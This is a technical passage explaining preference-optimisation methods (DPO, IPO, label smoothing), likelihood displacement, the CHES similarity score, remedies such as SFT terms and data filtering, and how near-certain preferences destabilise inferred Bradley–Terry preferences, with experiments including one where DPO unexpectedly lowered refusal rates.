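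Subtracting one line from the other gives ‖g_w − g_l‖², so a small DPO step on one pair never shrinks the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's. Jian and colleagues also state that such a step never shrinks the difference between the two probabilities, but their proof fails when the gradients point in similar directions, the case that matters for displacement. For example, if the preferred answer falls from 60% to 20% and the rejected answer from 20% to 2%, the ratio rises from 3 to 10 while the difference shrinks from 40 points to 18.

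The log-probability of the preferred answers can also reverse direction during training. Jian and colleagues tracked it in a DPO run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that it rose slowly and then fell. The bracketed term in the formula went from positive to negative over the same run. A check early in training could therefore miss displacement.

### Similar hidden representations

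The formula shows when the preferred answer's probability falls, but not which answers have gradients that overlap in this way. Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the model's internal geometry. Before each token, the network condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, W, and the token's logit is the dot product of W and h. To simplify the mathematics, Razin and colleagues treat each hidden representation as if training could adjust it directly rather than through the network's layers.

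Suppose each answer in a pair is a single token, and "No" is preferred to "Never". A DPO step moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, because this raises the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never". Every token's logit then changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with that direction. As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate of each vector measures negation and the second informality, with "No" at (3, 1), "Never" at (4, 0) and "Yes" at (−3, 1). The step direction is (−1, 1), toward less negation and more informality. The logits change by −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

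Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels what the two have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of "No". In all the models and token pairs that Razin and colleagues examined, the part of this difference perpendicular to the preferred token's vector was larger than the part parallel to it.

Training also adjusts the token vectors, moving W_No toward h and W_Never away from it, which always pushes the probability of "No" up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden representation stays fixed and only the token vectors change, the preferred token cannot lose probability, just as with free logits. Their proof also weakens an earlier explanation by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who proposed that pushing down the rejected answer squeezes probability into whatever is already likely. When the hidden representation is fixed,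 the upward push on the preferred token outweighs that squeezing.

For longer answers, the hidden representations at all the token positions matter. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

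The CHES score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. CHES simplifies the full expression by replacing the coefficient for each pair of token positions, which lies between −2 and 2, with 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so CHES gives a sizable minority the wrong sign.

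They tested the score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. The preferred answers lost the most log-probability in the highest-scoring group and gained log-probability in the lowest. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the similarity of their final hidden representations.

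CHES also depends on length, because nearly all hidden representations in current models point in broadly similar directions. If they were all the same unit vector, a 10-token preferred answer and a 20-token rejected answer would score 200 − 100 = 100. Swapping the lengths would give 200 − 400 = −200. Razin and colleagues therefore selected training data using a version of the score that divides by length.

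Other pairs in the dataset can lower the preferred answer's probability further. This is clearest when pairs contradict each other, with a token preferred for one prompt but rejected for another. But Razin and colleagues show that even pairs about different tokens can lower a preferred token's probability, because training on one prompt changes the shared token vectors, which affects predictions for similar prompts.

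The theory is less informative about where the lost probability goes. For single tokens, it goes mainly to those whose vectors point in the direction W_w − W_l. For whole answers, Razin and colleagues derived an expression but found no general description of the answers that gain. Jian and colleagues prove that the probability goes mainly to the most likely answer outside the pair, but they assume that all the remaining answers have almost no probability, which is nearly the same as assuming the result. This assumption can fail for long answers, because there are so many possible texts that the less likely ones can have a large total probability.

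### "No" over "Never"

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on having many training examples or many tokens per answer, or on the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. They asked in each prompt whether the model would say a given statement, such as that the ends justify the means. After a short supervised stage, they trained three open models for 100 steps with β = 0.1, repeating the run with ten different prompts for each pair of answers. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

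The probability of the preferred token fell at some point during training in every reported setting. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%. These figures are the largest falls between any two training steps, and the preferred token sometimes recovered. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 65% to 44% at one stage but finished about 84 percentage points above where it started.

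The reversal of meaning in OLMo-1B was brief. By step 5, "Yes" had gained an average of 40 percentage points across all eight stable runs. By step 25, most of the probability was on " no", a separate token with a leading space and a lowercase "n", and at step 100 it was still on variants of "no". A developer who stopped training at step 5 would have a model inclined to agree with statements it was trained to reject. By step 100, the model would disagree with them, but using a different spelling of "no".

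The reversal lasted longer with IPO, a related method that pushes the log-ratio toward a fixed target instead of using the logistic loss. In all ten IPO runs, "Yes" had gained 50 points by step 25. The learning rate was ten times lower, which may only have slowed the same sequence. Displacement also occurred without the supervised stage, although in OLMo-1B the preferred answer's probability fell less (from 98% to 85%) and "Yes" did not gain. The experiment shows that displacement can occur with a small dataset and short answers. It provides weaker evidence that training leaves a model with the opposite of the intended opinion.

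### Refusals that led to compliance

Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same type, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. They trained on about 370 of the prompts and tested on the rest.

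After one pass of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety, so the usual trade-off between the two does not explain the drop.

Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. These pairs tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, and the log-probability of the preferred answers fell during training. Training increased the probability of one refusal relative to the other, but lowered the probability of both.

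Choosing the winner at random when both answers were of the same type gave similar results, which suggests that the reward model did not steer training toward compliance by favoring mild refusals. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. With different data, in which humans had labeled one refusal and one non-refusal for each prompt, the preferred answers gained probability and refusals did not fall. That comparison is less controlled, because the answers came from many other models and the learning rate was one-fifth as high.

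For the original data, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate they tried that still left the loss below its starting value. A lower rate might have done less damage. They don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable. In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any probability the preferred answer loses goes to a wrong one.

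These results are from 2024, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. Jian and colleagues tested even smaller models in 2025 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Supervised training raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy from 36.3% to 44.3%, and DPO then lowered it to 35.4%. DPO lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy only from 50.5% to 49.6%. Both drops fit the prediction for mathematics, but accuracy alone doesn't show that displacement caused them.

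In a smaller test, Jian and colleagues asked the Qwen model for 11 × 12 and ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers. Training raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the model's most likely answer, which was in neither group. DPO can therefore shift probability from rejected answers to an unlabeled one even when the preferred answers also gain.

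### Adding a supervised term

The most direct remedy is to add the supervised loss that DPO leaves out:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w|x),

where λ sets the weight of the supervised term. The idea appeared alongside DPO itself. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a method called SLiC-HF, which combines a supervised term with a ranking loss that drops to zero once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. After that, only the supervised term affects the pair. DPO's loss never reaches zero, so it goes on widening the ratio, though with less and less force.

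Razin and colleagues prove that the extra supervised term adds ηλ‖g_w‖² to the change in the preferred answer's log-probability at each small step, so a large enough λ stops the fall. In the apology example with β = 0.1, the threshold at the start of training is λ = 0.5. Above it, both answers gain probability, because the single weight can't raise one without the other. The rejected answer gains more, so the ratio of preferred to rejected probability falls. The supervised term has this effect in models that can't separate the two answers.

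The supervised term has a second drawback: it pushes the probability of the labeled winner toward 1 even if judges barely preferred it. The KL-constrained policy no longer minimizes the combined loss. The term also helps only if the preferred answer is worth imitating. In some pairs in the SORRY-Bench data, both answers complied with an unsafe request, and the supervised term raises the probability of the preferred one.

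This may help explain why the remedy worked only moderately well in the refusal experiments. Razin and colleagues tried three values of λ and kept the one with the highest refusal rate. The term kept refusals from falling, but filtering the data raised them more. When Jian and colleagues added a similar term to DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it helped modestly on GSM8K but not consistently on UltraFeedback.

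Developers use the combination anyway. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to gather information in games such as twenty questions, and added a supervised term with a weight of 1 because of displacement. They average the supervised loss over tokens, while Razin and colleagues apply λ to the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 500-token answer, a weight of 1 on the per-token average corresponds to λ = 0.002, so a weight that worked in one study can't be copied into another without adjustment.

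Other variants weight the preferred answer's log-probability more heavily than the rejected answer's in the loss. This also pushes the preferred answer's probability up, but it breaks a step in the derivation of DPO, where the intractable term β log Z(x) cancels only because both answers have the same weight. One variant, DPOP, limits the change by applying the extra weight only when the preferred answer's probability has fallen below its starting value.

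### Filtering the pairs

A developer can remove the pairs that cause displacement instead of changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of their SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores and ran ordinary DPO on them. Refusal rates rose more than they did with the supervised term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

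Five percent of about 370 pairs is only 18 or 19. With batches of 32, one pass over them is a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset, so part of the protection may come from training less. The comparison did not include a random selection of the same size, which would have shown how much the score contributes. Less training alone can't explain why refusals rose above their starting rate, however.

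Computing the scores takes little compute because it requires only one pass through the data and no training. The main drawback of filtering is that it discards close comparisons, which can carry information that others lack because they help separate features such as accuracy and length. The scores also depend on the model, so a dataset filtered for one model may not suit another. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps general instruction following.

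### Bilevel training

Jian and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, Stable Preference Optimization (SPO), which runs supervised and preference training together. It divides the parameters into the network's main weights, φ, and small added matrices called adapters, θ. The goal is to minimize the DPO loss subject to the condition that φ minimizes the supervised loss, given θ. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimization sits inside another.

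Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would be far too slow. SPO instead copies the main weights, takes one supervised training step on the copy and treats the result as an approximate solution. It then updates both sets of parameters to reduce

L_DPO + λ(L_SFT − L*_SFT) + γ max(0, ‖g_l‖ − ‖g_w‖),

where L*_SFT is the supervised loss of the improved copy. The middle term penalizes the model for falling short of what supervised training could achieve. The last term penalizes pairs in which the rejected answer has the longer gradient. If the preferred answer's gradient is at least as long, a small DPO step can't lower the preferred answer's probability. Jian and colleagues describe this term as a guard against a rise in the rejected answer, but by their own inequalities it protects the preferred one.

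On GSM8K, supervised training followed by SPO reached 49.3% with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 54.4% with LLaMA-3.2-1B, about five and four points higher, respectively, than supervised training alone. On UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3.2-3B, SPO had win rates of 55.3% and 51.0% under two automatic judges, compared with 50.5% and 48.1% for ordinary DPO. The log-probability of preferred answers rose steadily in the UltraFeedback runs that Jian and colleagues plotted.

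The GSM8K comparison gave SPO two advantages over the DPO baseline. Its learning rate was about three times as high, and it kept training on correct solutions from a stronger model after the baseline's supervised stage had ended. A fairer test would give the baseline the same extra supervised training. Accuracy hardly depended on γ, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the supervised part. SPO also requires storing a copy of the main weights in memory, taking an extra supervised step for every update, computing second derivatives for the gradient penalty and tuning two more settings. The simpler combined loss avoids most of these requirements, but it did worse than SPO on both tasks in Jian and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

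## How near-certain preferences destabilize inferred ones

A Bradley–Terry model can fit the compared pairs almost perfectly and still make unstable predictions for pairs that no judge has compared. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) trace this instability to preferences close to 0% or 100%.

### Inference through a third item

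Suppose judges have compared i with k and k with j, but never i with j. The missing score gap is the sum of the other two:

s_i − s_j = (s_i − s_k) + (s_k − s_j).

Under Bradley–Terry each gap equals the log-odds of a preference, so the log-odds add. With p_ik for the probability that i beats k,

log(p_ij/(1−p_ij)) = log(p_ik/(1−p_ik)) + log(p_kj/(1−p_kj)),

and solving for p_ij gives

p_ij = 1 / (1 + (1−p_ik)(1−p_kj)/(p_ik p_kj)).

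The rule needs a single score for each item, so it fails if preferences form cycles.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the weak item k beats j only 2% of the time, and in the training data i beats k 99% of the time. Two models trained on these data learn slightly different probabilities that i beats k, 0.9801 and 0.9999, perhaps because of chance in the optimization.

| p_ik | Log-odds of i over k | Log-odds of k over j | Sum | Inferred p_ij |
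|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | −3.89 | 0.01 | 0.501 |
| 0.9900 (the data) | 4.60 | −3.89 | 0.70 | 0.669 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | −3.89 | 5.32 | 0.995 |

The two models' predictions differ by 2 percentage points on the pair in the data and by 49 points on i and j, which nobody compared. One model gives a 50% probability that i is preferred to j, and the other gives 99%.

The paper gives 0.96 for the last row and 0.95 in a later passage, but its formula yields 0.995. The odds of i over k are 9,999 to 1 and the odds of k over j are 1 to 49, so the odds of i over j are about 204 to 1. Xu and Kankanhalli's conference poster gives the correct figure, 0.9951.

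The effect also occurs when Thurstone's normal curve replaces the logistic function. The same inputs then give 0.50 and 0.95. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the inferred probability can be arbitrarily sensitive in any model where the win probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with the score gap.

### M-sensitivity

The derivative of p_ij with respect to p_ik shows how fast the inferred preference moves. A small change dp in a probability p changes its log-odds by dp/(p(1−p)). If p_kj stays fixed, the log-odds of p_ij and p_ik change by the same amount, so

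∂p_ij/∂p_ik = p_ij(1−p_ij) / (p_ik(1−p_ik)).

Substituting the formula for p_ij gives the version in the paper:

∂p_ij/∂p_ik = p_kj(1−p_kj) / (1 − p_ik − p_kj + 2p_ik p_kj)².

Xu and Kankanhalli call p_ij M-sensitive to p_ik wherever the absolute value of this derivative exceeds M. In the example, that absolute value is about 13 at p_ik = 0.9801, 22 at 0.99 and 49 at 0.9999. At 0.9999, p_ik can hardly rise, so the risk is that it falls. A fall to 0.999 lowers the inferred preference from 99.5% to 95.3%.

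The ratio in the first formula is large only when the known preference is nearly certain and the inferred one is not. This requires two strong preferences in opposite directions, as when i and j both nearly always beat k. If i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 98% of the time, the derivative is only 0.02, because i then almost always beats j. For the derivative to exceed 10, p_ik must be above 97.4% and p_kj below 9.1%, or p_ik must be below 2.6% and p_kj above 90.9%.

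Every combination of p_ik and p_kj is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The M-sensitive part of the square has area

½ ln((M−1)/(M+1)) + (1/(2√M)) ln((√M+1)/(√M−1)).

This comes to 7.4% of the square for M = 2, 0.32% for M = 10 and 0.08% for M = 20. Xu and Kankanhalli consider these regions "not negligible even for fairly large values of M". The area matches how often sensitive cases occur only if all combinations are equally common, and real preferences may cluster in the sensitive corners or rarely fall there.

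### A weak opponent gives little information

The instability arises from a familiar statistical problem, which is that a lopsided comparison gives little information about the gap between two scores. Two chess grandmasters will both beat a beginner almost every time, so their records against the beginner are little help in judging which of them is stronger. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) expresses this in a formula that weights the information in a comparison by p(1−p), where p is the probability that one option is preferred. The weight is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 for a 99% preference. Other things being equal, estimating the lopsided pair's score gap as precisely as an even pair's takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

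Suppose judges compare i with k 100 times and k with j 100 times, and k beats j twice. If i beats k 98 times, the inferred chance that i beats j is 50%. If i beats k 99 times it is 67%, and if i beats k all 100 times it is 100%. When i's true chance of beating k is 99%, i has about a 37% chance of winning all 100 comparisons and about the same chance of losing exactly one. The inferred preference between i and j therefore depends on one or two judgments out of 200. With 99 wins for i, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for p_ij of 15% to 96%. A hundred direct comparisons of i and j would narrow it to about 57% to 75%.

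Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, describe the same problem in methods that collect new judgments during training. The error in a reward is roughly the error in a win probability divided by the slope of the logistic function. This slope shrinks exponentially as the reward gap grows, so earlier guarantees for these methods required exponentially more judgments as the range of rewards grew. Some of these methods compare each new answer with one from the reference policy. Once the trained policy is much better than the reference, its answers win whether or not they are the best available. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the opponent with a recent version of the policy and prove that the required number of judgments then grows only polynomially.

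### Rankings of more than two items

Judges can also rank several answers at once. The usual model for this, Plackett–Luce, fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to one of the remaining items, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the exponentials of three items' scores are 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking the items in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

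Xu and Kankanhalli express the probability of one ranking in terms of the probabilities of others. They use pairs of rankings that differ only in the order of the last two items, because the ratio of their probabilities equals the odds between those two items. The sensitive region has area b²/(6aM²), where a is greater than 1, b lies between 0 and 1, and both depend on the other score gaps. This area is at most 4.2% for M = 2 and 0.17% for M = 10, a little over half the Bradley–Terry figures. Lengthening the ranking raises a and lowers b, which shrinks the area further. They conclude that longer rankings make preference models more robust but make the data more expensive to collect.

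The comparison of areas is weak support for this, because it compares different kinds of probability. Five items have 120 possible rankings with an average probability below 1%, so a change that looks small in absolute terms may double or halve a ranking's probability. The pairwise predictions are also no more stable than before. As Fang and colleagues note, Plackett–Luce implies the Bradley–Terry formula for every pair, so inference through a third item has exactly the same derivative as under Bradley–Terry. Rankings do help, because a judge who ranks i, j and k has compared i with j directly.

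### Small in probability, large in log-odds

The two models in the example differ by 5.3 in the log-odds of i over k and by the same amount in the log-odds of i over j, so nothing is amplified in log-odds. The difference for i over k looks small as a probability only because the logistic function flattens out near 100%.

For a trained policy, log-odds are the more relevant scale. In DPO with β = 0.1, a preference of 0.9801 for i over k corresponds to a trained margin of 39, and 0.9999 corresponds to 92. If the data contain one judgment of this pair, and i won, the loss is 0.02 under the first policy and 0.0001 under the second. Near certainty, then, a large change in the policy barely changes the loss, and further training may keep widening the margin.

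This matters most when two answers both easily beat a terrible one but differ in something important, such as whether they help with a dangerous request. Both policies are fine if the only choice is between i and k. If i and j are two good summaries, an unreliable preference between them does little harm to the user, though a small β can turn it into a near-total preference for one.

Xu and Kankanhalli constructed such a case with NVIDIA's reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. In the prompt, a user requests a poison that would make someone ill. In one answer, the assistant asks why the user wants to know, and the reward model gives this answer a 99.9% chance of beating a long, harmful reply. Adding a sentence to the answer that expresses reluctance to tell the user lowers this chance only to 98.2%. But against a shorter harmful reply, the same addition lowers the answer's chance of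 winning from 95% to 44%.

The example differs slightly from unstable inference because the reward model scores every answer directly, rather than inferring a preference between two answers through a third. The extra sentence lowered the answer's reward by about 3.3 points, and would do so whichever answer it was compared with. The long harmful reply scored so badly that this drop barely changed the win probability against it. A developer who tracks win probabilities on lopsided pairs could miss such a change, but raw score differences would reveal it. Xu and Kankanhalli wrote the answers to produce this pattern, so the example doesn't show how often it occurs.

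### Dogs, cats and birds

To test whether the effect appears in trained language models, Xu and Kankanhalli built datasets of questions about three animals, such as whether the model would rather have a dog or a cat. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of the samples comparing them. The share in which the second beat the third varied from dataset to dataset, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no sample compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO at β = 0.1, using all six orders of the animals and three random seeds. They asked each trained model 200 times which of two animals it preferred.

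The learned preferences swung from near 0% to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. Some models that agreed on one pair differed widely on another. A second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, behaved similarly. When the first animal beat the second in only 50% of the samples, the preference on the unseen pair tended to rise and fall with the preference for the second animal over the third. This fits the formula, because a 50% preference adds nothing to the log-odds.

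The 99% runs fit the formula less well. It predicts that the first animal's chance of beating the third should jump from 0 to 84% as the second animal's share rises from 0 to 5%, then rise slowly. All the instability should therefore fall within the first of the twenty steps. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some large swings occurred outside the sensitive region, and suggest that the model's existing biases and optimization difficulties caused them.

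Another possible explanation is DPO itself. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds in the data to the tenth power. If the starting model is indifferent between two animals, a 45% share in the data becomes 12% in the policy, and a 55% share becomes 88%. Sharp swings can thus occur on a pair in the data without any third animal, although a single pass of training may stop short of this optimum. Measuring βΔ on the unseen pair would separate the two effects better than counting answers. The experiment also has no supervised baseline, so it can't show that preference training is more sensitive than supervised training.

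### Chains in real training data

On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two language models, and each model is compared with many others, so a preference between two models can be inferred from their results against a third. In reward modeling, judges usually compare a given answer only once, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, so two answers are usually linked through the network's shared parameters instead.

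Even in log-odds, an error in a training pair's reward gap can produce a larger error in the prediction for a new pair. Suppose two features have unknown weights w_1 and w_2, and the reward gap is w_1 + w_2 in one training pair and w_1 + 1.1w_2 in another. A new pair that differs only in the second feature has a gap of w_2, which is ten times the difference between the two training gaps. An error of 0.1 in either training gap therefore shifts the prediction by 1. Poor connectivity causes this amplification, which can occur at any strength of preference. Near-certain preferences make it worse because their gaps are harder to estimate.

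### How common near-certain preferences are

Chen and colleagues say that one answer often dominates another completely, for instance when a question has only one correct solution. Xu and Kankanhalli looked for near-certain preferences by running two reward models on the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF and converting the score differences into probabilities. One model, from NVIDIA, gave the human-preferred answer a probability of at least 99% in 1,795 pairs (21%). The other, a smaller model from OpenAssistant, did so in 167 pairs (2%).

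A tenfold disagreement on the same pairs suggests that much of the certainty comes from the scale of the scores and not from the judges. The NVIDIA model's scores implied at least a 90% preference for one answer in 4,916 pairs, but the human judge had chosen the other answer in 31% of them. If the probabilities described the judges' choices correctly, that share should be below 10%. For the OpenAssistant model it was 6%.

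Human judgments are usually much less certain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Even when they had first called one answer "much better", they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time. If every such choice were an independent draw with the same probability of picking the generally preferred answer, that probability would be about 85%. The sample is small, and the answers differed in how they used personal information, which is partly a matter of taste.

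*Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Only 27.6% of the pairs had agreement both between the two crowdworkers and between the two experts. If every annotator had chosen the same answer with 99% probability, the figure would be about 96%. The annotators used a five-point scale, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two answers, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

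Labels from language models are more uniform than labels from people. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples and language models on more than 90%. Agreement between models may reflect shared biases, but it counts as a strong preference in training either way. Developers who replace human judges with models are therefore likely to get more pairs near the sensitive corners.

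Even with these averages, nearly everyone could agree on a minority of pairs, such as a correct sum against a wrong one. Current datasets have too few annotators per pair to show how strong those preferences are. The datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) include one with three to five human annotators per pair and another with a single annotator for most pairs. Five unanimous votes are compatible with a true preference of only 55%, and ruling out a true preference of 98% would take about 150.

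According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers must either accept less robustness or weaken the strongest preferences. But if a developer caps every preference at 98%, two answers that both beat a third more often than that will look equally good, however much they differ. When the choice between those two answers matters, comparing the two directly avoids both problems.

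## Preference strength and the size of the trained margin

Suppose 55% of judges would prefer the better answer in one pair, and 99% would in another. A dataset with one judgment per pair usually records the same result for both, that the better answer won. The label doesn't show how strong the preference was, and the right trained margin depends on that strength.

### The margin that fits the labels

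Let p be the share of judges who prefer answer A to answer B, and let Δ be the trained margin of A over B. Each judgment for A adds −log σ(βΔ) to the DPO loss, and each judgment for B adds −log σ(−βΔ). The average over many judgments is

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1−p) log σ(−βΔ).

Its derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − p), which is zero when σ(βΔ) = p. The optimum is therefore

Δ = log(p/(1−p)) / β,

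the log-odds of the preference divided by the KL coefficient. The table gives its value for β = 0.1. The last column is for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO derived below.

| Judges who prefer A | Log-odds | DPO optimum | IPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | no finite value | 5 |

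A margin of 46 is already enormous. It means that training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 10^20.

When a pair is judged only once, the observed share is always 100%, so the 55% pair and the 99% pair both fall in the bottom row. Shared parameters can reduce this effect by averaging over the labels of similar pairs, but the loss does not guarantee this.

### Why the KL penalty loses its force

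Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that unbounded margins can override the KL penalty. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability, whatever the strength β of the penalty.

The KL penalty can't offset an infinite reward gap because the penalty is finite. If the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, a policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69, so even with β = 10 the penalty is only 6.9. The penalty also weakens gradually as preferences approach certainty. On the log-odds scale, going from 99% to 99.33% is the same increase as going from 50% to 60%.

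Small samples make the problem common, since a few judges often agree by chance, and DPO's optimum is then to eliminate the losing answer.

Reinforcement learning from a separate reward model has the same optimum as DPO in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is safer in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits and gives finite scores that the KL penalty can outweigh. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model. A real DPO run also stops at a finite margin, but that margin depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

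"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" illustrates its argument by training a policy with one free logit for each of three answers on three judgments (A beat B, B beat C and A beat C). DPO put all the probability on A for every β tested, while IPO's result depended on β. Minimizing the IPO loss on the same judgments from a uniform reference gives A 45% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.1.

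In a second test, DPO reportedly eliminated an answer that had never won, while IPO lowered its probability only gradually. The dataset printed for this test contains no comparisons involving that answer. Neither loss could have lowered the answer's probability with that data, so the printed version is probably a mistake. The point still holds, because an answer that has only lost has no finite best-fitting score. Neither test used a language model.

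### A bounded alternative

IPO replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. The policy should maximize

average probability of beating a sampled answer − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the sampled answers come from whatever policy generated the dataset. The derivation of the optimal policy goes through as before, with this win probability in the place of the reward:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(win probability of y / β).

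Suppose A and B are the only answers and the sampling policy produces each half the time. A meets itself in half the comparisons, which counts as a 50% chance, and meets B in the other half. Its win probability is therefore 1/4 + p/2, and B's is 1/4 + (1−p)/2. The difference is (2p−1)/2, so the optimal trained margin is

Δ = (2p−1) / (2β).

Under IPO, the trained margin can never exceed 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. If everyone prefers A to B and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, the trained policy gives A 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The KL coefficient β therefore once more limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, though at β = 0.1, the usual setting for DPO, even the bounded margin makes A about 150 times as likely as B.

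Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also found a loss that needs only the winner of each pair:

L_IPO = (Δ − 1/(2β))²,

with Δ measured from the winner to the loser. A judgment for A pulls the margin toward 1/(2β), and a judgment for B pulls it toward −1/(2β). The average of the two targets is p/(2β) − (1−p)/(2β), the same optimum as above. Unlike the DPO loss, this one rises again if the margin overshoots.

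### What the bound costs

IPO's bound on the margin compresses differences in preference strength. Going from a 75% to a 99% preference multiplies DPO's optimal margin by more than four, but IPO's by less than two. Between 99% and 100%, IPO's margin grows by only 0.1 when β = 0.1. Lowering β raises the bound but scales every IPO margin by the same factor, so a developer can't use it to undo the compression.

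With one label per pair, every pair has the same target margin, however strong the preference. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that this target, βΔ = 0.5, is too large for pairs whose true reward gap is smaller and too small for pairs whose gap is larger. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference. The same margin would apply whether a bad answer beats a slightly worse one or a correct answer beats a dangerous one.

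A fixed margin may also be too small to change which answer is more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the IPO target is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a constant. If the log-probability of the rejected answer is 8 higher under the reference policy, that answer is about 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one. A trained margin of 5 still leaves it about 20 times as likely. Differences of this size are common between long answers, whose log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens.

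*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) disputes the claim that IPO keeps the policy close to the reference. It argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, not the probability of either one. Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss can't distinguish the two outcomes in the earlier three-answer example.

The appendix to the paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives a similar case. If the dataset covers only two of three possible answers, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss, because the third answer can have any probability. Their proof that the optimum is unique assumes that the sampling policy can produce every answer the reference policy can. IPO therefore prevents unbounded margins but not likelihood displacement, which also occurred under IPO in the single-token experiments.

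### Softer labels and ties

A simpler way to bound the margin is to treat every label as possibly wrong. Label smoothing assumes an error rate ε and changes the DPO loss to

−(1−ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ).

With label smoothing, the optimum for a single judgment is log((1−ε)/ε)/β, or 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. With many judgments, the margins in the table become 8.5 at a 75% preference and 21 at 99%. The ceiling is still the same for every pair, so label smoothing keeps margins finite but does not distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

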